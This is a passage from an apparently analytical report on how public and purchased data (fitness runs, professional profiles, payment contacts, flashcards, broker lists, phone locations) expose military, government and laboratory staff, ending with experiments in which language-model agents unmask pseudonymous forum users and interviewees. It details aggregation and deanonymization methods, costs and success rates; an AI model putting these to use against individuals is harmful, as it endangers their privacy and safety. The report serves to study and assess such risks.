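| Dutch forces | 900 | Soldiers whose names a regional broadcaster obtained |
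| British sites | 519 | Staff and relatives who had logged exercise since January 2026 |

Le Monde's figure for France counts Strava users who were active at military sites. Some may have been civilian employees, contractors, visiting allies or, as in Britain, relatives, so the count does not support the "18,000 personnel" that has circulated. Ynet News' *Strava fitness app exposed movements of 18,000 French military personnel* wrote of more than 18,600 military personnel, slightly above Le Monde's 18,599. The figure is plausible in scale, since Bourdon put the French forces at 200,000 and 18,599 would be about 9% of them. It is safest to treat it as the maximum number of French soldiers Le Monde found, and the number whose movements revealed anything sensitive must be smaller.

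The totals also do not show which country's forces are most careless, because the counts cover different periods. De Morgen, the newspaper behind the Belgian count, went back twelve years, while The i Paper covered about three months. Private profiles further complicate the comparison. Kis reports that only about 7% of the French profiles were private after a year of monitoring. About a third of the Belgians had profiles that were not public, but De Morgen was still able to count them. A restricted profile therefore hides less than its owner might expect, although Bourdon said that he and Schirer could not have gathered the great majority of their material if the guards and sailors had used one.

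The cases involve senior people as well as junior ones. In August 2026 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant showed that the head of the country's military intelligence service had left years of rides and runs public, which let its reporters work out where he lived, according to DutchNews' *Military intelligence chief exposed his home address on Strava* (2026). His ministry had been aware since 2018 that such apps endangered its personnel, according to its answer to questions in parliament after the case of the 900 soldiers, in Nordkamp, Kathmann and Tuinman (2025), *Vragen van de leden Nordkamp en Kathmann*.

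The French army has handed out a guide to social media since the early 2010s. Schirer said that some users make their profiles private after each article, but new public profiles appear within months. *BYD, Tesla, Strava, Tinder… La DRSD met en garde les bases militaires* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reports that French military counter-intelligence was again warning bases about connected devices and apps in August 2026.

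### Whether anyone has used a run to plan an attack

Journalists have shown what an enemy could learn from these records, but there is much less evidence that an enemy has used them to kill. The most cited case is that of Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander. A gunman shot him dead in 2023 while he was running in Krasnodar, in southern Russia. Ukraine had accused him of taking part in a missile attack that killed 23 civilians. He regularly logged runs and rides on a public Strava profile, and the gunman caught him near the end of a route he often took.

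None of this shows how the killer found him. A runner who habitually takes the same route through a park can be ambushed by anyone who has watched him for a week, tracked his phone or talked to a neighbour. Suspicion grew because Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, "liked" Rzhitsky's last uploaded run a few hours after the killing. The like shows that Budanov could see the profile by then, but not that anyone had studied it before the killing. Budanov said his service had nothing to do with the attack.

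*Strava* (2026), the5krunner's timeline of such incidents, states as fact that someone tracked Rzhitsky and killed him on his regular run. Bourdon was more cautious, telling the inquiry that the killers had "probably" waited for Rzhitsky on his usual route, though he placed the killing in 2024. The killers could plausibly have used Rzhitsky's public runs to plan the ambush, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

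凤凰网's *跑步APP泄露基地机密？* (2026), an item from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix that relays British reporting on the war with Iran, describes an American navy contractor who regularly logged runs around a base in the Middle East on a running app. His record stopped for two days and resumed at a local hotel. Six days later Iran struck the base and bombed the hotel. A special operations expert quoted in the item thought it "almost certain" that Iran was using the app to track American forces.

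The sequence is suggestive, because an observer tracking an evacuation would look for a short gap followed by runs in a new place. But the journalists already knew which hotel Iran had hit when they told the story. A fairer test would compare how often Iran struck all the hotels where Americans had logged runs with how often it struck similar hotels where Americans stayed but logged none. Iran may also have had other sources. Satter (2026), in *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says*, described reports reaching military officials that someone was targeting American forces in war zones with commercially available phone locations, which can reveal a hotel full of soldiers even if none of them logs a run.

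*How Iran may have used fitness apps, social media & online ads* (2026), a post on a US Navy forum, describes a Los Angeles Times report from November 2026. Citing security experts and the US military, the newspaper reported that Iran had combined social media, fitness apps and online advertising data with satellite imagery to learn the routines of bases and choose targets. Militarnyi's *Iran Used Social Media Data and Russian Satellite Imagery* (2026) adds that Russia had probably supplied the imagery. Because the military is one of its sources, the newspaper's account is stronger than the story of one hotel, but it does not isolate what the fitness data contributed. Iran already knew where the large bases were, though knowing when people there eat, sleep or exercise could have helped it choose when to strike.

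### What case reports leave out

Bourdon and Schirer are unusual in having described failed searches as well as the successful ones that newspapers publish. They found guards for three presidents, but their searches failed for the leaders of China, Germany, Britain and Turkey. People in China do not use Strava. The German chancellor has no secluded holiday home or training ground where guards would stand out from other runners, and too few British and Turkish guards were on the app. Three successes in seven attempts is still a high rate for two people using laptops, but anyone who read only the published articles would have overestimated it.

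Some successes also go unpublished. Bourdon said that he and Schirer had found the Charles de Gaulle off Yemen in 2024 but left it out of their reporting because the positions were months old. He said they regularly locate other military vessels, including nuclear attack submarines. Nobody can therefore calculate a success rate from the published cases, and the number of mistaken identifications is also unknown. Le Monde's photographs of guards beside presidents are strong evidence that it identified those guards correctly, but for the thousands of people in the base surveys, the main evidence that someone works at a base is often a run recorded inside its fence.

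People also did most of the work. GIJN's account of the bodyguard and submarine investigations, the most detailed available, mentions a Python script that collected and plotted activities, but no AI. No use of AI has come to light in the other investigations either. Schirer told the inquiry that the work was fairly easy for someone with some programming skill. People chose the places to search, recognised faces in photographs, understood the joke about the box and decided when a match was good enough to print. The cases therefore show what could be inferred from the data without a language model agent, but not how many of the human steps an agent could take over.

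## Cases involving professional profiles, profile views, payments and photographs

A running log shows where someone was and when, but seldom what they do for a living. Bourdon and Schirer partly filled that gap with LinkedIn, where some bodyguards had named their employer. Payment apps, study aids and academic papers can also reveal people's jobs and contacts.

### Jobs and clearances on professional profiles

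In 2025 ASIO, Australia's domestic security service, said that more than 35,000 Australians on a single networking site had profiles suggesting access to sensitive information. About 7,000 of them mentioned work in defence, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025). Another 400 said they worked on AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. These counts rely on what people say about themselves, so they probably include some who have changed jobs or who exaggerate.

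Fewer Australians now state outright that they hold a security clearance. iStart's *Spy boss* reports an earlier ASIO scan that found nearly 16,000 doing so, down from more than 22,000 in 2021. By August 2025 the figure was nearly 2,500, according to RNZ (2025). The scans may not have covered the same sites, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the warnings had some effect. The effect on security is harder to judge, because an outsider can still guess that someone who lists a submarine project has a clearance, even if they have deleted the word from their profile.

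Britain's Ministry of Defence told its staff in 2022 to remove their clearances from professional profiles immediately. Taylor (2022), in *Federal workers are advertising their security clearances on LinkedIn*, found Americans who advertised access to top-secret material and sent connection requests to a few of them. Almost everyone in this tiny sample accepted, although US counterintelligence officials advise government staff never to accept requests from people they don't know. According to U.S. Army Criminal Investigation Command's *Configuring LinkedIn for a More Secure Professional Networking Experience* (2020), a member's contacts, and their contacts, could by default see the member's whole list of connections. A stranger who got one acceptance could therefore see the names of colleagues who had never mentioned a clearance.

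Commercial services now compile such profiles. In January 2026 The Daily Beast's *Humiliation for DHS as 1,000+ ICE Staffers Out Themselves Online* reported that over 1,000 employees of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, had named it as their employer on social media. A recruitment website had used AI to gather details about staff at ICE and other large organisations, including personal email addresses and phone numbers. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, replied that it would prosecute anyone who "doxxes" its officers (publishes their private details). It did not answer when asked whether that included the recruitment site.

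WikiLeaks published a similar collection in 2018, before language model agents existed, though The Daily Beast suggested that AI had made such collections possible. IAPP noted at the time that WikiLeaks claimed its searchable database held the LinkedIn profiles of as many as 9,300 ICE employees, with their job titles, work histories and cities. The recruitment site mainly added contact details, which let a stranger phone or threaten a person as well as identify them.

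Readers can also mistake a compilation of public profiles for a leak. News reports described an activist database of ICE staff as the agency's largest data breach. Raw Story's *ICE agents out themselves on LinkedIn as Kristi Noem threatens prosecutions* cites an analysis by the magazine WIRED, which found that the database relied heavily on information apparent employees had posted themselves. If an agency responds by looking for an insider, it may leave the public profiles unchanged.

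### What a profile view discloses

Viewing a profile can also leave a trace. When one LinkedIn member opens another's profile, the site notifies the owner and may identify the visitor. An official who looks someone up can therefore reveal an interest in that person, and sometimes the official's own name or employer.

The Army's guidance describes two settings that limit this. In the site's semi-private setting, the profile's owner sees the visitor's job title, industry and location but not their name. In the anonymous setting, the owner does not learn who visited, but a visitor with a free account can no longer see who has viewed their own page. Under both settings, existing contacts still see the visitor's full name and photograph.

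The guidance recommends the semi-private setting as a minimum, which is weak protection for someone with a rare job. In the invented example of the naval technician, only 40 people at her base maintain her type of sonar. If a stranger messaged her and she looked at his page to see who he was, her job title and town would narrow the visitor down to about 40 people, and a visit ten minutes after his message would suggest it was her. Investigators face a similar problem, since several visits in one week from people in the same line of government work could warn a suspect that an inquiry had begun.

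The documented consequences of profile views come from courtrooms. A US federal judge, William Orrick, fined the law firm Alston & Bird $10,000 after an investigator for its jury consultant used LinkedIn during jury selection, according to ABA Journal's *Why federal judge fined Alston & Bird $10K for conducting jury research*. Orrick bars lawyers from viewing potential jurors' pages because he regards the automatic notice of a view as contact with a juror. Thornley explains in *Juror Contact in the Digital Age* that American bar associations disagree about this, and some allow lawyers to look even when the site reveals who they are.

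These disputes show that profile-view notices reach people and can identify the visitor. The risk to security and laboratory staff is plausible, but there is no well-sourced public case of a profile view exposing one of them. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because only the site and the person viewed see the notice, and a spy who learned something from it would keep quiet. The nearest parallel is the Israeli reporter who noticed a supposed Texan on Strava, but he spotted uploaded runs, not a profile view.

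A careful adversary can also avoid leaving this trace by reading copies of profiles. Someone who looked up an ICE employee on the recruitment site or in the WikiLeaks database would not have appeared among the visitors to that employee's LinkedIn page. The trace is more likely to expose a curious employee than a prepared professional.

### Payment contacts

Venmo, an American payment app, lets users see one another's friends and any payments that the owner hasn't hidden. In 2021 The New York Times mentioned in passing that President Joe Biden had used it to send his grandchildren money. BuzzFeed News then found his account in under ten minutes. Biden's payments were private and he had fewer than ten friends on the app, but Venmo then offered no way to hide a friends list. The list included an account that appeared to be his wife's, which helped the reporters confirm that the account was his.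 They followed the links from account to account and found nearly a dozen relatives, as well as senior White House staff and their contacts.

BuzzFeed News withheld the usernames. After its reporters contacted the White House, the friends disappeared from Biden's Venmo account, and by late that evening his and his wife's accounts were offline. Venmo replied that customers could always make their transactions private, but did not address the exposed friend lists. Fortune (2024) reports that Venmo later let users hide these lists.

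The reporters saw that one stranger had already tried to exploit the links by sending requests to at least two members of Biden's extended family, asking them to get the president to give him money. The requests were only a nuisance, but a more capable person could have used the same list to pose as a member of Biden's circle.

Four years earlier, an offhand remark by another senior official, then FBI director James Comey, had led a reporter to social media accounts that were probably his (Hackett, 2017, *How a Reporter Outed Undercover Accounts Likely Belonging to FBI Boss*). In both cases the first clue came from speech, which privacy settings do not cover.

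Venmo's new setting did not prevent a similar exposure in March 2025, when reporters found that the Venmo friends list of Michael Waltz, the US national security adviser, was public. Waltz had just added a journalist by mistake to a group chat about air strikes in Yemen. The list held 328 people, including lobbyists, journalists and members of the military, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's National Security Advisor Left His Venmo Friends Public*. The Independent's *Mike Waltz and Susie Wiles left sensitive information on public Venmo accounts* names the White House chief of staff as another official with a public account. Boguslaw (2025), who had reported on the defence secretary's account a few weeks before, says that Waltz's account disappeared about ten minutes after Boguslaw asked for comment.

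Boguslaw took the journalists on the list as evidence that Waltz was close to the press. The National Security Council answered that Waltz had unsurprisingly met people in the media as a congressman and Fox News contributor. The list doesn't establish how close they were, because Venmo encourages users to import their phone contacts, and a "friend" may be someone whose number Waltz saved years ago and never called. A missing name also proves little, since the journalist in the group chat was not among Waltz's Venmo friends, although his number had evidently reached the chat somehow.

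A contact list is more useful for choosing whom to impersonate, since an impostor needs only a name that the official will recognise. It can also endanger the people listed. BuzzFeed News found reporters on the lists of officials from the first Trump administration, which could have helped someone identify the reporters' sources. Boguslaw published Waltz's full list, arguing that any knowledgeable adversary already had it. That may be true, but publication also made the list available to people who would not have known where to look, and Waltz's setting, not their own, had exposed the people named.

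### Study flashcards

In 2021 Foeke Postma of Bellingcat found that American soldiers who guarded nuclear weapons in Europe had been using public flashcard websites to memorise security details. The cards covered all six European bases that reportedly store the weapons. AFP reported that some cards noted which vaults held live weapons, and others gave camera positions or the "duress words" that a captured soldier would use on the phone to signal trouble. Leaked documents had already revealed where many of the bases were, but their procedures had stayed secret.

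The flashcards stated secrets such as duress words outright, so an observer did not have to combine separate traces or interpret a clue like a gap in a sailor's runs. Postma found the cards with ordinary web searches. They disappeared after he contacted NATO and the US military, and the Air Force told Vice that it was investigating "the suitability of information shared via study flashcards". This response suggests that the cards were genuine, but it does not show that every card was accurate or up to date.

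Some cards had been public since 2013, and NTI's *When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App* notes that many stayed visible for years. Deleting them did not fully undo the exposure. Vice found that an internet archive had kept copies of many, and that at least two of about 50 sets were still viewable when it published its article.

In a similar case in 2026, a set of online flashcards was public from February until 20 March and appeared to contain confidential security information about US border facilities in Texas. Its owner made it private less than half an hour after WIRED messaged a phone number that might have been theirs, according to Ars Technica's *CBP facility codes sure seem to have leaked via online flashcards* (2026). WIRED could not verify that a border agent or contractor had written the cards. The border agency said it was reviewing the incident and that a review did not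 imply wrongdoing.

### Beer ratings and the background of a photograph

A year before the flashcard report, Postma had examined Untappd, an app on which people rate beers and record where they drank them. He found a drone pilot whose entries listed the bases he had visited at home and abroad, and a senior intelligence officer who had logged more than 7,000 drinks (Stars and Stripes, 2020). Postma wrote that comparing the entries with other social media made it easy to find such people's homes.

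Untappd records a place only when the user selects it, so an entry is weaker evidence than a run recorded by satellite positioning. Someone might log a beer at a secret base as a joke. The nearly 600 visitors shown on the app's page for Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, could also have included relatives, contractors and guests.

Photographs removed some of this doubt. One user had checked in three times at Camp Peary, a CIA training site in Virginia, and had posted pictures showing parts of the base. An observer could match those features to a satellite image, and deleting the photographs' metadata would not have prevented this. The check-ins had already named the location, so the observer had only one site to compare.

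Other pictures showed military identity cards, a debit card with its number visible, and what looked like sensitive military documents. Postma thought a beer app might lead to such mistakes because users photograph the table or desk along with the bottle, sometimes after drinking.

The Pentagon replied that social media endangers its personnel because others can collect and combine what they post, and that its guidance is broad rather than specific to each app. Broad guidance covers apps that security staff have never heard of, but a soldier who has learned to switch off a fitness tracker may not see a beer rating as the same kind of risk.

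### Laboratory staff

Scientists' careers require public records that show in some detail who works on what. A paper lists its authors and their employers, a conference programme shows who spoke on which subject, and a staff page places each person in a research group.

At a national laboratory that does both open and classified work, a physicist's open papers show their speciality. Classified work may leave only a gap in their publication record, but that gap can also be revealing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading nuclear physicists in the West had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly guessed that this was due to secrecy and wrote to Stalin urging work on a bomb. As with the submariners, a gap shared by several people was stronger evidence than one person's would have been. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research, so it is hard to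 say how much his letter mattered.

Papers from biological laboratories usually name the organism studied, and many journals require a statement of who did which part of the work, so a reader may be able to tell who handled a pathogen and who only analysed the data. Laboratories can't easily leave these details out, because other scientists need to know how an experiment was done, and funders and employers need to know whom to credit.

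Some AI companies publish credits that group a model's contributors by task. Job changes add more recent information. If four chip designers announced within three months that they had joined the same small AI company, a rival could reasonably suspect that the company was planning its own chips. Four such hires would mean much less at a company that hires hundreds of people a month. None of these records reliably shows who can access a model's weights, the numbers a company would most want to protect from theft, because two people with the same job title may have different access.

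Purchases can also reveal what a site contains. The Australian Department of Defence describes a case in which procurement officers had replacement hardware sent directly to the site of a defence asset. Investigators later found that the supplier had links to a foreign government. Nobody installed the hardware, but the order had already given the supplier the site's address and an indication of what equipment was there. A laboratory that orders specialised parts under its own name runs the same risk.

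There is little good evidence that anyone has used such traces against laboratory staff. The clearest demonstration that the method works is the US government's search of academic papers, which identified foreign researchers with undisclosed military ties. Several of the campaigns that Casoria and Romano compiled targeted academics, though mostly for their knowledge of policy. SBS reports that ASIO has described an academic with links to a foreign government who broke into a restricted laboratory and filmed its contents. The break-in shows how much someone wanted to see inside, but not that staff pages or publications played a part. Targeting AI companies through public records is plausible but poorly documented.

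### What each trace reveals and who can remove it

| Trace | What it mainly reveals | What remains uncertain | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional profile | Identity, role, past employers | Whether it is current and true | The person |
| Profile view | Interest and timing, sometimes role or identity | Why the visitor looked | The visitor, by changing a setting beforehand |
| Payment contacts | Contacts | How well the two people know each other | The account holder, though a contact's list may still show the link |
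| Study flashcards | Procedures and places | Who wrote them, and whether they are accurate | The author or the website |
| Beer-app entry | Place and timing | Whether the person was really there | The person |
| Photograph | Place, equipment, companions | When someone took it | Whoever posted it |
| Paper or conference list | Identity, role, colleagues | What the person works on now | In practice, nobody |

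The last column covers only the original, since archives and compilers may keep copies of anything that was once public. Most of the originals disappeared quickly once someone asked about them. Waltz's account was gone in about ten minutes and the border flashcards in less than thirty. Some of the nuclear flashcards had been public for eight years by then, because it took that long for anyone to notice them. In each of these cases, a reporter or outside researcher noticed the material.

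The traces also complement one another. A LinkedIn profile gives a person's employer, and an Untappd entry may add a time and place. To combine them, an observer has to establish that both belong to the same person, often from a shared name, photograph or friend. A drone pilot who logs beers under an invented name, with no picture of himself and no colleagues among his friends, makes that much harder, even if his LinkedIn profile stays public.

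## Data for sale and the US government's own test

In most of the cases so far, someone such as a sailor, a relative or a press office had made the revealing detail public. Data brokers also hold records on people who post nothing. A team at Duke University tested how easily a stranger could buy such records on American service members, and journalists obtained location data from phones at military sites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had its own investigators look for what an adversary could learn about the US armed forces.

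### Buying lists of service members

For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues spent a year studying this trade with funding from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They searched 533 brokers' websites and found thousands of mentions of the military, including advertisements for mailing lists of military families. They then approached 12 brokers and bought eight datasets from three of them. Together these held about 50,000 records, though some people may appear in more than one.

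The records cost between 12 and 32 cents each. One broker charged $625, or the often quoted 12.5 cents each, for a list of 5,000 active-duty personnel with their home addresses, email addresses and mobile numbers. All eight datasets together cost a little over $10,000. Other brokers advertised military records in much larger orders for as little as one cent each. Lermen and colleagues' agents cost $1 to $4 for each profile, so a buyer could easily spend more on analysing a record than on buying it.

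One dataset listed the income, credit rating, religion and political affiliation of 4,951 people in and around Washington, and whether children lived at home. Another covered 15,000 people and had checkboxes for 15 health conditions, and a third recorded an interest in gambling. Such facts are useful for coercing service members, who can't hide them by locking down their social media accounts.

Some entries may be wrong. Brokers infer some of the data they sell, so a recorded interest in gambling may reflect only a weekend in Las Vegas. One of the three sellers promised at least 90% accuracy but seemed to check only the email addresses. The Duke team contacted nobody on the lists, so no service member confirmed an entry.

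Unlike most of the newspaper reports on Strava, the Duke study described its failed attempts, which gives a better idea of how available the data is. Three of the 12 brokers sold data to the researchers. Two others objected that they could not verify the buyer as a company, one broke off contact after a problem with the team's credit card, one stopped replying, and one said it could not pick out active-duty personnel. The researchers dropped the remaining four themselves, mostly because the data seemed similar to what they could get elsewhere or because the broker wanted a confidentiality agreement, so three is the minimum number of brokers that would have sold to them.

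The three brokers that sold data asked few questions. One wanted to verify the team's identity by phone but dropped the requirement when the team agreed to pay by a different method. The other brokers' refusals prevented little, because the team could buy similar data from a less careful competitor.

The team then returned to the same three sellers with an .asia web address and an internet connection that appeared to be in Singapore, and all three sold to it again. One said it was having difficulty internally because it could not vet the company. That seller withheld income and credit data but supplied home addresses and phone numbers, and later suggested that the team buy 100,000 records at once. Another sold a list that included people around three military bases, with the ages and sexes of their children.

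A foreign intelligence service might have found it easier or harder to buy the data than the researchers did. The researchers gave a Duke billing address, which could have reassured any seller who looked it up, although only one broker asked about it. But an intelligence service could have set up a front company convincing enough to satisfy the two brokers that wanted to see a company. The purchases also predate a 2025 US rule restricting bulk sales to certain countries, so they are better evidence of what brokers hold than of what a hostile state can buy openly today.

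### Phone locations around military sites

The Duke team bought no location data but discussed it with two brokers. One refused to sell locations around sensitive places such as military bases. The other said it would be easy to work out where people lived, even on a base.

This data often comes from ordinary apps. CPJ, a press freedom group, describes a German journalist, Ingo Dachwitz, who had let a weather app track his location and later found his data in a broker's free sample. Apple and Google assign each phone an advertising ID, which lets a buyer join separate locations into a trail. The trail carries no name, but *Targeting the EU*, an investigation by the German news site netzpolitik.org and four other European news organisations, explains that the points cluster around a person's home and workplace. A telephone directory or a doorbell sign can then supply the name. A purchased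 list of service members' home addresses could supply names for many phones at once.

The US military has known of the danger since at least 2016, years before language model agents existed. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Wyden and members of Congress from both parties describe a contractor's briefing to senior special operations officers that year (Wyden, 2026). The contractor had tracked phones from US special operations bases to a disused cement works in Syria, where US and allied troops were reportedly gathering for operations.

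In 2024, journalists showed that outsiders could get similar data for free. heise online's *Media research* reports that netzpolitik.org, the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk and WIRED received 3.6 billion phone locations from a US broker. According to Wyden, the data covered 11 million devices, and 12,313 of them appeared to have spent time at or near at least 11 military sites in Germany. One was Büchel, an air base that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. *The European Front in Commercial Data Exploitation*, from the US think tank CSIS, adds that later reporting traced data on US forces in Europe to a Lithuanian company, which had sold it to the US broker.

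The journalists identified several people in the data, including someone who worked for a German intelligence service. They also found that some device IDs and times were wrong, so the true number of phones was probably below 11 million. The broker offered the sample as a preview of a subscription costing about $14,000 a month, and promised subscribers almost live positions from phones around the world. The journalists based their analysis on the sample, which was several months old. Old locations can still reveal where an officer lives, but finding a moving unit requires recent ones, and the journalists did not test whether the subscription would have provided them.

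Two free samples from Belgium held about 278 million records. *Targeting the EU* counted 543 devices at NATO's headquarters, 264 at the European Commission's and 756 at the European Parliament. Some of these phones probably belonged to visitors or contractors, and brokers sometimes pad their data with invented IDs. The reporters found the home addresses of five people who worked or had worked for the EU, three of them in senior positions. Two of the five confirmed that the data showed their home, their workplace and their movements in Brussels. NATO asked the journalists not to link any phone at its headquarters to a named person, which suggests it thought they could do so.

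GIJN's *From the Panama Papers to the Epstein Files* reports that Le Monde and its partners also used a commercial sample to locate French spies, police officers and soldiers, as well as staff at Belgian military bases, high-security prisons and nuclear power plants. They located some ordinary citizens within minutes.

Location data can include people who would never appear in a fitness-app investigation, because they only need to have carried a phone with an app whose location data is sold. But coverage is uneven. According to CPJ, one Belgian sample held about 100 million locations from a million devices over two weeks, an average of about seven per device per day. A digital rights campaigner in Brussels appeared only once in the reporters' data, while a journalist appeared often enough to reveal his home and where he had been on holiday. Such a sample will probably reveal some of a headquarters'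 staff, but it may contain only a single point on a motorway for a particular general, or nothing.

### Whether adversaries have used the data in war

Purchases and free samples show what data is on sale, what it costs and roughly how many people it covers, but not how often people come to harm because of it. The best official evidence on that comes from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, it told Congress of "multiple threat reports" that adversaries were using commercially available phone location data to target or watch its personnel.

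Wyden and his colleagues took this as confirmation that adversaries were using such data to target American forces in a war zone. Central Command was vaguer in its reply. It did not give the number of reports, name an adversary or say whether any attack followed. It also did not say how many reports concerned watching a site such as a barracks and how many concerned choosing one as a missile target, which is very different.

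The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) adds that an unnamed US official believed people linked to Iran had used advertising databases to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. Iran and its allied militias struck several hotels in the region during the war and injured some American contractors. But experts told the newspaper that linking particular attacks to phone tracking would take further investigation. Iran could also have used human spotters or the hotel reviews and Facebook posts that some personnel had written.

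Iran may also have been able to find the phones without buying data. Phone companies exchange messages to connect customers who are roaming abroad, and an operator can misuse these messages to request a phone's rough location. The Financial Times saw records of a wave of such requests that networks in the region had blocked, and an expert linked at least some of them to an Iranian operator. So proof that Iran had tracked a phone to a hotel would not show that it had used commercial data.

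A US official told the newspaper that any claim that data tracking had "played a significant role in attacks" was inaccurate. That is compatible with Central Command's reply, since Iran may have tracked phones without relying on them to choose targets. The denial deserves some caution, because the military had allowed its personnel to keep personal smartphones in the region and had an interest in playing down the consequences. According to *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026), the military had disabled ad tracking on the phones it issues by September 2026, but service members' own phones remained exposed.

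### What GAO's investigators found

GAO's criminal investigators searched for details about military personnel, families and operations that an outsider could obtain. They used open and covert methods on ordinary websites, sites that require a login and the dark web, which is accessible only with special software. GAO then combined the results with published research and interviews to write four invented scenarios. It was not trying to catch an adversary collecting or using such details. The report also criticised the Pentagon's training and security policies.

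| Scenario | What investigators found | What GAO supposed an adversary could do next |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier operations | Ship positions on forums and tracking sites; relatives' posts about port visits and contact with sailors; a private group where the ship's press team posted promotions and squadron details | Project the route, attack the ship with drones or sabotage it in port; trace and blackmail sailors' families |
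| Military capabilities | Photographs of training slides about a past international exercise; images of parachute training that showed equipment and aircraft interiors | Buy manuals for the equipment, copy it or look for weaknesses; infer plans for joint operations |
| Personnel and families | A press release picturing a service member who had completed sniper training, which led to a date of birth and family photographs; brokers offering alleged contact details of service members | Buy more data, find the person's children and their schools, and threaten or abduct a child |
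| Leadership | No finding reported | Track a senior official at a conference through announcements, a spouse's photograph, a fraudulent QR code and an intrusive phone game |

The scenario about families has the best support because the investigators did part of the search themselves. An identifier in the employer's press release led them to the service member's date of birth and pictures of relatives. Since the search began with that release, the service member may have posted nothing. But this was one person, and GAO does not say how many others the investigators tried or how long the search took.

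The investigators learned a good deal about the carrier's location and crew, but GAO reports no attempt to forecast its route. They could have tested such a forecast by predicting the next port call from public material and checking whether the ship arrived. An adversary would also have needed access to the press team's private group, and GAO does not explain how its investigators learned what was in it. The closest real case in the report dates from 2011, when a military enthusiast's posts revealed details of American air operations in Libya. GAO does not say that an enemy used them.

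The other two scenarios rely partly on hacking. In support of the military capabilities scenario, GAO cites researchers who in 2018 discovered a hacker selling military course books and manuals. More careful posting would not have prevented that sale. In the leadership scenario, the official scans a fraudulent code and installs a game that can read the phone's messages and location. An attacker with that much access would hardly need to piece together public traces.

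Officials in the Pentagon's intelligence and security office judged the scenarios realistic and plausible, and said they had seen adversaries target family members during deployments. Their view is some evidence because they see incidents that never become public, but they gave no figures, and a plausible attack may still be rare. At least one colleague, an official responsible for keeping military missions running, did not see how digital traces could cause a mission to fail.

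GAO reports no use of AI in the investigation and mentions it only as a technology that could make aggregating personal data faster and more accurate. The investigators' work could have served as a human benchmark for a language model agent, but GAO did not publish the number of people they searched for, the hours they spent or the mistakes they made, which a fair comparison would need.

### Number plate readers

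In October 2026, officials at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment around the world, described a newer worry to a reporter, the networks of cameras that American police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations use to read number plates. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military building resilience against emerging OPSEC risks from automated surveillance networks* (2026) quotes the officials anonymously. One official compared the cameras to a line of observers posted along a route, each reporting what passes.

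The officials said these networks make it easier to learn service members' patterns of life and to spot signs that a unit is about to deploy. One added that advanced AI models help adversaries exploit such data on a larger scale. This official worried less about a camera reading a plate than about someone working out what the vehicle's movements meant and when something would happen.

These are the opinions of unnamed officials, who offered no measurements and no example of an adversary doing this. The point about timing is reasonable. A single car at a base gate reveals very little, but if several hundred regular commuters stopped driving there in the same week, an observer might suspect a deployment, as with the matching gaps in the submariners' runs. An agent could help look for such changes across many bases, but it would first need the records, which are mostly held by police forces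 and camera companies rather than posted on public websites. Nobody has yet posed as an ordinary customer to see who would sell number plate records, as the Duke team did with mailing lists.

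## Experiments in which agents identify pseudonymous people

The journalists who traced the bodyguards and submariners did much of the work by hand, and GAO reported no use of AI. Since January 2026, several research teams have tested language model agents on one part of this work, identifying the person behind a pseudonymous account or an interview transcript with the names removed. This would help an adversary because people write things under a pseudonym that they leave off a professional profile. An engineer at an AI company might ask a forum for advice about debts or a quarrel with her manager, and a foreign recruiter could use either once he knew who she was.

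### Accounts with a known owner

A researcher who asks an agent to unmask a truly anonymous user usually can't check the answer. Lermen and colleagues therefore studied users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from their forum accounts. The researchers had a language model delete the link, along with names, usernames, personal websites and anything else that a simple search would trace to the owner. They left in broader facts such as a university, a city or a hobby. An agent with web access then tried to name the person, and the researchers checked its answer against the deleted link.

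The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users (67%) with a precision of 90%, so it gave about 25 wrong names and no name for the remaining 87 or so. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, which works out to about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

The team also ran two smaller tests on Reddit. The agent named 13 of 25 people who posted on academic forums and got five wrong. It named 9 of 36 people who had shared their LinkedIn profile on a forum about software careers, with one wrong name. The researchers suggest the second group was harder because many of its members' posts, once direct identifiers were removed, discussed software jobs in general terms without mentioning an employer or project. Both samples are small, but the results fit the idea that success depends heavily on what people write about.

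### Scientists in redacted interviews

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, 125 of them with scientists, after removing some identifying details. The interviewees had not linked the transcripts to their names, so identifying them is closer to a real search, but researchers have no list of correct answers.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out 24 scientists' transcripts that mentioned published work, and an agent then searched for the publications. The agent was very confident about seven matches, and Li accepted six after reading the transcripts and papers. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Lermen and colleagues cite this result as six recovered identities. That overstates it, because a match to a paper with five authors leaves five candidates,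 though some of the six matches were theses with a single author.

In the seventh case, the scientist's project was probably still under review, and the agent found earlier papers by a team with some of the same members. Li expects such people to become easier to identify once their papers appear, so a transcript that is safe when released may not stay safe.

Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The dataset is therefore a weak test of careful anonymisation. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took a more systematic approach, using a standard tool to detect and mask names, organisations and similar terms in 53 transcripts that an agent had already linked to someone. Agents still identified 26 to 40 of the 53, depending on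 the model. Masking names has limited effect because a description of an unusual project can identify its author just as well.

Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' transcripts and judged nine identifications correct, with a precision of 82%, which implies that the agent offered eleven names and got two wrong. The nine correct identifications are 27% of the 33 transcripts, but in a blog post Lermen and colleagues report them as 7% of all 125 scientists. The lower figure is more useful to a scientist assessing her own risk, since she may not have described a project as distinctive as those in the smaller group.

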